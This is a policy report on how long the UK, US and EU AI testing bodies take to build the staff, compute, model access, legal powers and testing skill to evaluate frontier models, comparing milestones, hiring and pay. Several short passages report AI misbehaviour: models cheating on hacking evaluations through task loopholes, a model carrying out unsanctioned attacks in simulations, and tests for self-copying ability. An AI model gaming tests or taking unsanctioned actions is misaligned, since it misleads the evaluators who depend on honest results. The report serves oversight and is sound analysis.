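# How long governments take to build technical capacity to oversee AI

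## What technical capacity is and how to tell when a government has it

Since 2023 several governments have set up bodies to test and oversee frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. These are chiefly the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Models lose this status quickly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made by the American company Anthropic, was a frontier model when British and American officials jointly tested an upgraded version of it in late 2024, but two years later it no longer is.

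The best documented of these bodies are British, American and European. The UK institute is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the science ministry that was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which began work in April 2023 according to *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies.

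The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its NIST web page now gives its name as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. This change followed an executive order of 29 September 2026 that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

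The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), enforces the EU AI Act on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different tasks. The Commission created the office in January 2024, and it can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026).

These bodies learn about models mainly through evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Hamin and Edelman write in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post on the US centre's research blog, that the purpose is to assess and compare how models perform on different tasks. Often the test is a set of problems and a program that grades the answers. The UK institute has also built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that a model must attack in 32 steps. AISI's *More compute, more capability*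 estimates that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results from May 2026 in which a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six out of ten attempts. Evaluating a model before its developer releases it is called pre-deployment testing, and it matters most to governments because they can still act on the result.

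A government that cannot run evaluations depends on the companies that sell frontier models for information about them. The developer picks the tests and decides how much effort to put into them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, points out that safety reports rest on judgements about what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nothing compels companies to disclose these as decisions. The developer's report may well be accurate, since no outsider knows the model better, but a government without testers cannot find out whether it is.

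### The five parts

Technical capacity is a government's ability to find out for itself what an AI model can do and to act on what it finds. It depends on staff, computing power, access to models, legal powers and testing skill. Several episodes in 2026 show how much less useful the others can be when one of these is missing.

The EU AI Office gained its legal powers before it had enough staff to use them well. From 2 August 2026 it could demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. A few days earlier, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the unit that runs the evaluations. The whole Office has about 125 people, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. In the same article, Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the AI Act in the European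 Parliament, calls the staffing nowhere near enough for the risks. The difference between the two figures is a reason to count technical staff, the researchers and engineers who build or run tests, separately from total headcount. A regulator gains little from demanding a developer's safety file unless its staff can tell whether the tests in it are sound.

A tester's computing budget limits what its tests can reveal. Models read and write in tokens, which are fragments of words, and every token costs money. The UK's AISI found that models solved around 8% of its short hacking tasks only when the budget was 10 million tokens or more. No model finished "The Last Ones" on fewer than 30 million. Even with excellent researchers and full access, a team with a budget of 5 million tokens would therefore have wrongly reported that no model could carry out the attack.

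A government needs access to a model to test it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos had far-reaching hacking abilities and gave a preview to a small group of mostly American companies instead of releasing it. The UK institute tested the model before deployment. The European Commission had tried for weeks to get access "but to no avail", its spokesman Thomas Regnier conceded in The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*.

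The Commission could only ask at that stage because its legal powers had not yet begun. Regnier responded to the refusal by saying that once enforcement started in August, the Commission would ensure access if it needed it, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Legal powers differ from the other four parts because a body can do a great deal of testing without them. The UK institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration, and the US centre's remit is to "establish voluntary agreements" with developers. But such a body cannot compel a developer that refuses to be tested or to fix the problems a test finds.

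Skill at testing AI models is the easiest part of technical capacity to overlook, because a bad test still produces a score. If a task contains a loophole, a model can score well without having the ability it was meant to measure, and NIST warns that such an evaluation "is not measuring what we think it is". The problem is common. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

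### Capacity on paper and capacity in use

Governments tend to describe their capacity by what they have put in. The UK's AISI lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion, and pre-deployment access to leading models. Headcount, budget and mandate make up a body's capacity on paper, which indicates what it ought to be able to do.

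The weakest evidence that a government body is using its technical capacity is a test it has run. A fault that the test exposed is stronger evidence. In September 2026, for example, the UK institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The strongest evidence would be a decision that changed because of the test, such as a delayed release, a repaired safeguard or a cancelled purchase, but outsiders seldom see this. AISI states that its access lets it support companies' safety decisions, but that statement does not identify any decision that changed. Regnier likewise told reporters that the EU rules had already forced companies to hand over information, but declined to give details.

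A government body can be invited to use an AI model a month or more before it gets access. On 1 June 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was about to join the group with access to Mythos. A month later, the Commission confirmed that the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", following an American export ban, as quoted in MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Counting invitations in June would therefore have overstated the EU's access.

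Political scientists have long had a version of the same dispute. In *What Is Governance?*, Fukuyama (2013) compared four ways to judge the quality of a state: its procedures, such as whether officials are hired on merit; its capacity, meaning its resources and the professionalism of its staff; its outputs, such as literacy or health; and its autonomy, the freedom politicians leave officials to decide how to carry out a task. He rejects outputs, citing American research from the 1960s which found that pupils' friends and families affected their results much more than public spending did, so test scores are a poor measure of the government that runs the schools. The World Bank's *How can we measure state capacity?* describes others, including Robert Rotberg and Craig Boardman, who would still judge a state by what it produces.

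Fukuyama's objection applies less to a testing body, because an evaluation is largely the body's own work, whereas literacy depends on schools, parents and much else. It still applies in part, because a body that relies on voluntary access can test only what developers agree to share. A year with few publications may therefore reflect unwilling companies as much as weak staff. Evidence of use is the better guide to technical capacity, but paper figures help to explain it, and neither is reliable alone.

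He also notes that Brazil's state has "islands of excellence" that a single national score would miss. A hundred or so testers inside a ministry could be one such island, and their skill would be very weak evidence of capacity in the rest of the government. Capacity therefore has to be compared between individual bodies.

### Five milestones and the evidence for each

Dating the same five steps for each body lets us compare bodies with different laws and budgets. The build time for a step is the number of months from the political decision to create the body to the day the body reaches that step.

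| Milestone | What it means | What dates it |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | The government creates the body | The legal decision or official announcement |
| First technical team | Researchers and engineers are at work on tests | Staff figures in the body's progress reports |
| First published test of a frontier model | The body releases results of its own | The publication date |
| Routine pre-deployment testing | Testing before release is normal practice, not a one-off | A run of reports covering successive models |
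| Binding powers | The body can demand information or model access and punish refusal | The day the powers start to apply |

The dates used to measure build times are less certain than they look in a table. Publication lags behind the work, so counting up to publication overstates how long an institute needed. AISI reported in February 2024 that it had begun pre-deployment testing, but published its first technical results in May. A law can also enter into force before the powers it grants begin. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models began two years later, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Reference works also contain errors. The OECD's entry for the AI Office gives a start year of 2004, although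 the entry's own text places its founding in 2024.

Routine pre-deployment testing is the hardest step to assign a date to, because no single event marks it. The UK institute and the US centre published joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December. Two reports in two months look like the start of a routine, but only later releases could confirm one. The steps can also happen out of order. The UK institute has published tests for more than two years without binding powers, and a body with such powers may not go on to test routinely.

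### Capacity can shrink

A milestone shows that a body could do something at the time, but the body may since have lost that ability. Staff with experience at AI companies can return to the industry, taking knowledge that isn't written in any manual.

A government can lose technical capacity when its tests become too easy for new models. The longest of the UK institute's short hacking tasks would take a person 12 hours. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was solving all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and AISI acknowledged that the newest models were at the limit of what the set could measure. The institute had lost no staff or funding, but it was less able to distinguish between strong models, and it began to build harder tests.

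A government can also stop its testers from publishing results. They can still brief ministers, so some capacity remains, but nobody outside government can check it or learn from it. When a testing body publishes nothing, outsiders can't easily tell secret work from inactivity. The US centre's remit, for example, covers both unclassified evaluations and cooperation with the intelligence agencies.

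A government that sets up such a body may find that its technical capacity accumulates. Teams reuse their tools, as the UK institute does with Inspect, the testing software it made public in April 2024, and people get better at designing tests with practice. Fukuyama holds that no state can raise the professionalism of its officials in a short time, which suggests that a late starter mainly needs patience. Capacity may instead depend on money and political attention, and be lost when they go. The US centre has been renamed twice in under a year and a half. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that applauds the present administration's AI policy, complains in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that the centre has neither a basis in statute nor adequate funding, and wants Congress to protect its mission from political turnover.

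If capacity accumulates, the numbers of technical staff and published tests should increase every year, even through elections and tight budgets. If capacity instead follows money and attention, both should rise sharply after a summit or a scare and fall once ministers move on to other issues.

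## From political decision to first model tests

The British and American governments each took about 13 months to get from announcing a testing body to publishing its first test of a frontier model. The EU AI Office has existed for more than twice that long, but the Commission's account of the Office does not mention a published test. Much of the gap comes from what each government asked its new body to do first.

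### Counting the months

The UK timeline starts on 24 April 2023, when Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which did not yet have a chair. Testing was a small part of the plan. In *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the government promised to build national AI capabilities and widen the use of AI across the economy, and it expected the first pilots in public services within six months.

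Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June. On 7 September the government renamed his group the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its first progress report, the taskforce described its mission as building a research team that could evaluate risks from the most advanced models (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Researchers from DeepMind and Microsoft had already joined, so the taskforce had its first technical team within four and a half months of the April announcement. In late October Sunak announced that an AI Safety Institute would continue the work, and the institute published its first test results on 20 May 2024.

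Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the US centre on 1 November 2023 at Sunak's AI summit at Bletchley Park, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit*, so the American count starts on that date. The count for the EU AI Office starts on 24 January 2024, the date the OECD's entry on the Office gives for the Commission's decision.

| Milestone | UK institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
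|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 24 April 2023 (0 months) | 1 November 2023 (0 months) | 24 January 2024 (0 months) |
| First technical team | 7 September 2023 (4 months) | By 22 October 2024 (at most 12 months) | Undated |
| First published test of a frontier model | 20 May 2024 (13 months) | 19 November 2024 (13 months) | None named after at least 27 months |
| Routine pre-deployment testing | 18 December 2024 (20 months) | 18 December 2024 (14 months) | None named after at least 27 months |

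All three bodies score zero for founding because an announcement counts as founding. In the US Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden, Department of Commerce to Establish* (2023), officials promised only that they "will establish" an institute.

The American date for a first technical team is the latest that the team could have started work, because the centre's own engineers and scientists helped test the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024. The European column relies on the European Commission's page *European AI Office*, updated after May 2026. The page lists technology specialists among the staff and describes the Office's power to evaluate models, but the Office could have run a test that the page does not mention.

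This section dates routine testing from December 2024, when the second joint British and American report, on OpenAI's o1, came out. Testing continued in Britain, where AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, for example. In the United States, a new administration took office a month after the o1 report, so the date marks when routine testing began there but is little evidence that it continued.

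The 13 months for Britain's first published test run from 24 April 2023 to 20 May 2024, but the figure depends on the starting point. It is about 14 months from March 2023, when ministers first mentioned the taskforce in a review of security and foreign policy, and 11 months from Hogarth's arrival in June. It is a little over six months from November 2023, when ministers presented the AI Safety Institute to Parliament.

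British officials tend to use the November date. *Our First Year*, by Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung, then the institute's director and chief technology officer, reported in November 2024 that the institute had evaluated 16 models in its first year. Comparing that year with the American centre's first year leaves out six months of British preparation.

The two first tests also differed in substance. The AI Security Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* describes the British one, which covered five models already on the market, identified by colours instead of names. Several models answered more than 600 chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. They solved simple hacking problems but struggled with those meant for university students, and basic tricks got past every model's safeguards.

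The institute had tested unreleased models before that, but without publishing the results. In the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth wrote that his staff had tested a frontier model before its deployment. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the institute had also tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024.

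The American centre's first published test took place before the model's release, which is harder to arrange, but it used more limited test materials. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the two institutes ran separate tests and shared their findings with Anthropic before release. To test hacking, the Americans used 40 publicly available challenges. The model solved 32.5% of them, against 35% for the best comparison model. The British used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. Private challenges give better evidence, because the solutions to public ones may be in a model's training data. NIST called all the findings preliminary, citing limited time and resources.

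### How the British taskforce saved time

When Hogarth arrived, the science ministry had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with frontier AI experience, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join. The taskforce filled the gap by borrowing people from universities and a non-profit. Yarin Gal became its research director while keeping his post at Oxford. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic, helped for about six months before returning to academia. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, came on secondment to design tests of AI's effects on society.

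The taskforce also partnered with organisations that already knew how to run evaluations. One was ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release for the ability to copy themselves and adapt. According to its second progress report, the taskforce had 11 such partners by 30 October 2023 (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). The institute had more than 20 by February 2024.

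The institute borrowed tests as well as staff. Its own experts wrote 10 of the 105 hacking problems in the May 2024 results, and the other 95 came from competitions for school and university students. All but one of the long software tasks came from METR, formerly ARC Evals. A government that wrote every test itself would have needed much longer to publish any results.

Downing Street, the Prime Minister's office, helped the taskforce a good deal. Ilott had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office before becoming the taskforce's director, and Downing Street's data science team helped supply computing power. The taskforce also did not have to win access to models by itself, since several large AI companies promised the government early and deeper access in June 2023.

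The taskforce also had a deadline, because its researchers had to prepare ten-minute demonstrations of AI risks for the ministers and executives at the Bletchley summit. The summit opened on 1 November 2023, eight weeks after the first progress report. Nine companies agreed there that governments could test their next models before and after release. Three months later, Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute* that pre-deployment testing had begun.

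Some of this borrowed capacity did not last. Hogarth measured progress by his researchers' total years of experience in frontier AI, which rose from 3 in June 2023 to 50 in September and 150 at the end of October, but reached only 168 in January. Krueger had left by then, and Rumman Chowdhury, whom the taskforce had announced in October, was going to collaborate in other ways.

Hogarth said he had used the months after the summit to consolidate the team, which would explain the slowdown. The slowdown also fits the idea that capacity follows political attention, but the number of technical researchers still rose from 23 in February to over 30 in May, which favours his account. Combined years of experience is also a poor measure, because a famous adviser who comes in one day a week can add as much to it as a full-time engineer.

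### Three legal forms

The UK institute is part of a ministry, and setting it up took no Act of Parliament. The taskforce followed the ministry's normal rules, although Hogarth called it "a start-up inside government". The ministry's top civil servant answered for its spending, Treasury controls applied, and new staff came under the usual policy on conflicts of interest. No legal exemption explains its speed. The Prime Minister's interest set it apart, and its chair reported to him as well as to the science secretary. Another government could copy the legal form and still get a much slower body if its leader cared less.

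Ministers chose not to make the institute a regulator. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), they said that it would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model and that companies would share information voluntarily. They argued that AI developers had no clear channel for telling governments what they knew, that competition law and trade secrets limited what developers could tell each other, and that an institute trusted by every side could pass information between them. Companies may well be franker with testers who cannot fine them. Being inside government also gives the institute access to secret knowledge about weapons and cyber attacks, which some evaluations need.

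The institute's weakness is that it depends on the goodwill of both companies and ministers. In November 2024, Ilott and Leung welcomed a government plan to put it on a statutory footing, which they called critical for its power and independence. The institute still had no regulatory power in 2026, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a *New York Times* report reprinted in The Star.

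The American government put its centre inside NIST, an agency with more than 120 years of experience in measurement, so the centre had expertise from the first day. Its first chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, had already led NIST's work on its guide to managing AI risks. NIST's standing with industry may also have helped the US Department of Commerce bring about 280 members into an AI safety consortium within a year.

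Being part of NIST also gave the centre other work. Besides evaluations, President Biden's executive order on AI asked the Commerce Department for standards, guidance and ways to authenticate AI-generated content. In the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, the centre's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said that its first priority would be to carry out the order's tasks.

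According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the centre did not sign agreements for access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models until 29 August 2024, ten months after Harris's speech. It then finished testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet in under eight weeks. Negotiations may have caused most of the delay, but the centre was also hiring during those months, and a partnership with the British from April 2024 gave it experienced colleagues to work with. The dates alone aren't enough to separate these causes.

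The next president can easily change a centre created by executive order. In June 2025 the new administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute and rewrote its list of tasks, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*.

The EU went furthest in law by making the testers part of the regulator. According to the OECD, the AI Office is the only EU authority that supervises providers of general-purpose models. If its staff find a dangerous ability in a model, colleagues in the same office can order the provider to act, whereas British testers have to persuade someone else to act. The Commission set up the Office by its own decision, but the Office's powers come from the AI Act, so removing them would require changing the law.

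This form took the longest to produce a test, partly because the Office had to prepare the rules before it could enforce them. It coordinated the drafting of a code of practice for developers, wrote guidelines and worked with standards bodies. The Office also has to promote the use of AI. Of its six units, one handles AI safety and another regulation, while the rest deal with robotics, health, innovation policy and AI for social benefit. Its binding powers over these models began in August 2026, 30 months after the Commission's decision.

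The Office could still have tested models by agreement in the meantime, as the British did. Companies might have been wary of giving a future enforcer access, although OpenAI did give the Commission access to a new model in 2026. The legal form explains part of the delay, but the order in which the Commission chose to work probably explains more.

### Other countries and their network

Several governments copied the British idea. The OECD lists the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore, and *The New York Times* adds Australia, China and India. By November 2024, Ilott and Leung counted ten equivalents of their institute in an international network. US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had announced the plan for the network that May, as the Seoul summit began, according to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*.

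It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its main task is to develop shared methods for evaluating AI. The members met in Seoul in July 2026 to set out best practice. A report on an earlier meeting, published before India's AI summit in February, covered points of agreement and open questions. A joint exercise in 2025 dealt with testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats.

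There is much less evidence that the other institutes have tested frontier models on their own. AISI's blog has carried news of its partnerships since early 2024:

| Country | Documented work with the UK institute or the network |
|---|---|
| United States | Joint published tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and, in July 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 |
| Canada | Partnership from May 2024 to share testing expertise and exchange staff |
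| Australia | Agreement of May 2026 to work on evaluation methods and share research |
| South Korea | Host of the 2024 summit and of the network's July 2026 meeting |

On this record, the American centre is the only one to have published model tests with the British as its only partner, and the other three mainly coordinate. The evidence that those three mainly coordinate is weak, because a British blog would miss a test that South Korea or Canada published alone. It is strongest for Australia, whose institute opened only in 2026 and has had little time to publish.

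Coordinating first is a sensible choice for a smaller country. Other governments already use the UK institute's Inspect software, and Leung travelled to Australia to meet government leaders the year before the Australian institute opened. A country that starts later can skip some of the work the UK institute did in its first year, but it still needs people who can run the software and a developer willing to let them test an unreleased model.

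### Recognising a slow start

For a body that has published no test, 18 months after its founding is a fairer warning threshold than one year, which the British and American bodies missed by 26 and 18 days respectively. The EU AI Office exceeded the 18-month limit in July 2025. A body that has published nothing may still be testing, so signed access agreements and named research leaders are also useful signs. The US centre had both before it published anything.

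A new body needs a permanent head more than an established one does. The British taskforce had no chair for its first two months and made little visible progress until Hogarth took over. The UK institute had only an interim director in the spring of 2026, yet it published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model.

A change of mandate before the first results is the least reliable of the three warning signs. In September 2023, Britain's taskforce switched from promoting AI to evaluating its risks, which probably sped up its work by giving the researchers one clear job. A change is more worrying when it adds duties or makes staff drop half-built tests.

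The British institute published its first results, and the American centre its first pre-deployment test, without any power to compel a developer. This weakens an argument the Commission could make, that its progress should be measured from 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand access to a model. Measured from then, the Office is a few months old and would match the British and American pace if it published a test by September 2027.

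## Hiring and keeping technical staff

The UK institute ran its first tests with the help of borrowed researchers, some of whom left within months. To keep testing, a government needs its own employees, and it has to recruit them under rules it wrote for ordinary officials. The UK institute did this fairly quickly, with a net gain of about four technical staff a month between May 2024 and August 2025. The EU AI Office was slower. Its unit for frontier models had no permanent head for 18 months, and the Office as a whole took about two years to reach the size the Commission announced in May 2024.

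### From permission to first day

A public body needs permission to fill a post before it can hire anyone. In July 2026 the European Commission invited applications for about 40 contract posts enforcing the AI Act, spread over 2027, before the money for them was in place. According to the Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget and its long-term budget from 2028, and the Commission may postpone or stop the recruitment.

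The UK institute found a partial way round this step. It piloted "Class Approvals", which speed up hiring but keep the usual interviews and oversight, according to Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at the institute, in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. The name suggests that one approval covers a group of posts. A Commons committee had pressed for faster recruitment in May 2024, when it wanted the next government to "empower" the institute to recruit the staff it needed, according to Research Professional News.

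Pay limits affect who applies, and the call for applications can also put people off. Candidates for the EU posts had to fill in a form by 8 September 2026 and register separately in the database of EPSO, the EU's personnel selection office. They needed EU citizenship, thorough knowledge of one EU language and a satisfactory command of another. When a post falls vacant, the Commission searches the database and may invite the best matches to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both. Passing the test does not guarantee an offer.

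The UK AI Security Institute's selection process is closer to that of a technology company. Its advert for a post managing research on AI hacking, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, closed on 30 August 2026 and lists a screening interview, a take-home work test, a technical interview about that test, a behavioural interview and half an hour with senior leaders. The institute reviews applications as they arrive. A work test is better evidence of whether someone can do the job than a multiple-choice test that candidates for many other EU jobs also sit. Wallich warns that in Britain too, standard methods such as name-blind recruitment and uniform interview panels make it harder to spot people with rare technical skills.

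The British process then slows down at security clearance. Anyone who takes the hacking research post must obtain SC clearance, a level of vetting for people who handle government secrets, and should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years. People of any nationality may apply, so the residence condition probably excludes more foreign researchers than the nationality rules do. Wallich calls the clearance process lengthy, without giving a duration, and says it can keep experts who are new to the country from sharing what they know in classified settings. The EU call asks for character references, but its eligibility conditions do not include a security clearance.

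The time between application and first day is easier to estimate for the EU. Someone who met the September deadline could start between January and December 2027, almost four to almost 16 months after the deadline. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written in about September 2025, reported that the process usually took several months. In the article, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, said that some candidates took other jobs while they waited.

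Senior posts took much longer to fill. Applications to be the Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty a year later, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported for MLex. By the start of August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If this is the same job under a slightly different name, the Commission filled it between 12 and 20 months after applications closed.

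### What governments pay

The UK institute pays more than normal civil-service rates by adding a "technical allowance" to an ordinary salary. It places the hacking research post outside the government's pay framework for digital and data jobs, on the grounds that the work needs deep expertise in frontier AI. The top level pays £145,000, made up of a £74,605 base salary and a £70,395 allowance. The level below has the same base salary, so only the allowance can reward the extra experience.

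The allowance also costs the government less than a higher salary would, because the employer's pension contribution is 28.97% of base salary, excluding the allowance. For someone paid £145,000 in total, the contribution is about £21,600 a year, compared with about £42,000 if it were calculated on the full amount.

| Employer | Yearly pay | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute, August 2026 | £65,000 to £145,000 for most offers | About $88,000 to $196,000 |
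| EU AI Office, 2025 | Salaries in recent job postings | $55,000 to $120,000, with very little tax |
| Top AI companies, 2025 | Packages for technical workers | Often over $1 million, and in some cases hundreds of millions |

The EU and company figures come from an article in Transformer, which also gives the exchange rate used to convert pounds, $1.35 to the pound. The British range is much higher than the EU one in the table, but EU staff keep more of their pay, so the gap in take-home pay is smaller.

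Neither body pays close to what the companies do. A company researcher on $1 million earns about five times the UK institute's top salary and more than eight times the highest EU figure. No plausible allowance would close that gap. Governments can still pay enough that researchers who want the work can afford to take it, and compete on other things. The UK institute advertises access to unreleased models, time for learning and freedom to publish. The EU AI Office can offer the chance to apply a binding law to the largest AI companies, which the UK institute cannot.

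Pay seems to influence moves between the EU AI Office and the UK institute. Transformer reported, based on LinkedIn profiles, that at least two people left the Office for the institute in 2025. But Friederike Grosse-Holz had moved the other way, from London to Brussels, and three moves are too few to show what draws people.

### How the UK institute passed 100 technical staff

AISI's technical staff grew from just over 30 in May 2024 to about 90 by August 2025, out of about 250 staff in total. By June 2026, AISI reported having "100+" technical staff.

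These figures imply a net gain of about four people a month over the 15 months to August 2025. If "100+" is close to the true number, growth then slowed to about one a month, with about ten people added in ten months. This slowdown is uncertain, because an organisation can leave "100+" on its website long after it has passed 110 or 120. The earlier growth is better documented, and it continued through the general election of July 2024 and the change of government.

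Hogarth told Transformer that the institute was deliberately designed to be free of much of the usual bureaucracy, but only four exceptions are documented, and none needed a new law. They are the technical allowance, the exemption from the digital pay framework, the pilot of Class Approvals, and the opening of many technical roles to nearly all nationalities.

Openness to foreigners may have mattered most, because removing a citizenship rule enlarges the pool of candidates. The technical allowance closes only part of the pay gap with companies, and faster approval shortens the wait without adding candidates. It is hard to prove that openness mattered most, since the institute does not say how many of its technical staff come from abroad.

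### Changes at the top and departures

The UK institute has had three directors. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, left in autumn 2025 to become the science ministry's interim director general for AI. Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, took over as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. In August 2026 Henry de Zoete became director and Beaumont returned to GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*.

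The institute kept access to some experience through each change of leadership. Ilott moved to a more senior job in the ministry responsible for the institute. De Zoete had advised the government on AI for years and played a key part in setting up the institute. Hogarth has been chair throughout. The institute's place in government may be less stable than its leadership. UKTN calls the science ministry "now scrapped", although the institute's website still named the ministry as its parent when it posted de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

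Jade Leung's move is the most serious of these changes for the testing work, because she was the chief technology officer. She had also been the Prime Minister's adviser on AI since August 2025, and she gave up both posts for personal reasons at the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says that she will also take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. It says the Prime Minister will have a new adviser but does not mention a new chief technology officer.

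Most of the institute's staff whose departures are on public record did not go to AI companies, despite the higher pay there. Wallich now works for the Constellation Institute, an American non-profit that supports AI safety research. Antony Declercq, who led the institute's work on the design of AI security regulation, joined the think tank RAND (RAND, *Antony Declercq*). Both men worked on advice and strategy, so their choices are weak evidence about engineers, who have much more to gain from a company salary and little reason to announce the move.

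The number of staff lost to companies therefore remains unknown. The staff figures are net of departures, however, so the institute hired enough people up to August 2025 to replace those who left and still add about 60. This limits how much damage the losses to companies can have done.

### Why the EU AI Office grew more slowly

Only EU citizens can work for the AI Office, which excludes the British, American, Indian and Chinese researchers who make up much of the field. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is very small. Many of its members have moved to the United States, and others prefer European AI centres such as London or Paris to Brussels.

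The Commission is also under pressure to balance the 27 EU nationalities among its staff. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubts that any hard rule requires this and thinks it is an implicit political wish. That wish can still slow hiring, because if the best three candidates for three posts come from the same country, somebody may want to look further.

A researcher who leaves a company for Brussels takes a large pay cut and has no guarantee of a job after the first year. The posts in the July 2026 call start with a one-year contract, which can be extended to a maximum of six years in total. In tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian account of a Politico article, Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called for competitive pay and secure contracts.

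The call's 40 posts are for technology specialists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals, so not all of them will go to testers. The call gives no breakdown by profile. An enforcement team does need lawyers, since its orders to developers must be able to survive a challenge in court.

The published figures for the Office's staff appear to conflict because they count different groups. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave members of the European Parliament counts for the whole Office and for its safety unit. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reported these counts before the new powers began. Politis counted the safety and regulation units together. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) refers to 38 additional people.

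| Count | Who it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 36 or 37 | The AI Safety unit, which oversees the most advanced models | Stan; tportal |
| More than 40 | The same unit, slightly earlier | Pisonero Hernández |
| 71 | The AI Safety unit plus the Regulation and Compliance unit | Politis |
| More than 125 | The whole Office, including lawyers, economists and assistants | European Commission |
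| More than 140 | The whole Office, in Virkkunen's answer | Pisonero Hernández |

Most of these figures are consistent. If the safety unit has 36 or 37 people, the regulation unit has about 35. The figure of 125 is probably out of date, because Transformer reported the same number in 2025. The drop from "over 40" to 36 is harder to explain. Some people may have left, or Virkkunen may have included trainees or colleagues on loan.

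McNeil's figure of 38 probably refers to either the existing safety unit or the 40 posts planned for 2027, since it is close to both numbers and does not match any recorded group of new arrivals. The number of technical staff is lower than any of these figures. Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's 41 staff had technical backgrounds, which means at least 21 people, compared with more than 100 at the UK institute.

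In December 2024 the German MEP Axel Voss counted about 85 staff in the whole Office, about 30 of them working specifically on the AI Act (Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*). If those 30 belonged to what are now the safety and regulation units, the two units grew by about two people a month up to August 2026. That is half the UK institute's rate for technical staff, even though the Office's figure also includes lawyers.

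### What 160 staff by 2030 would require

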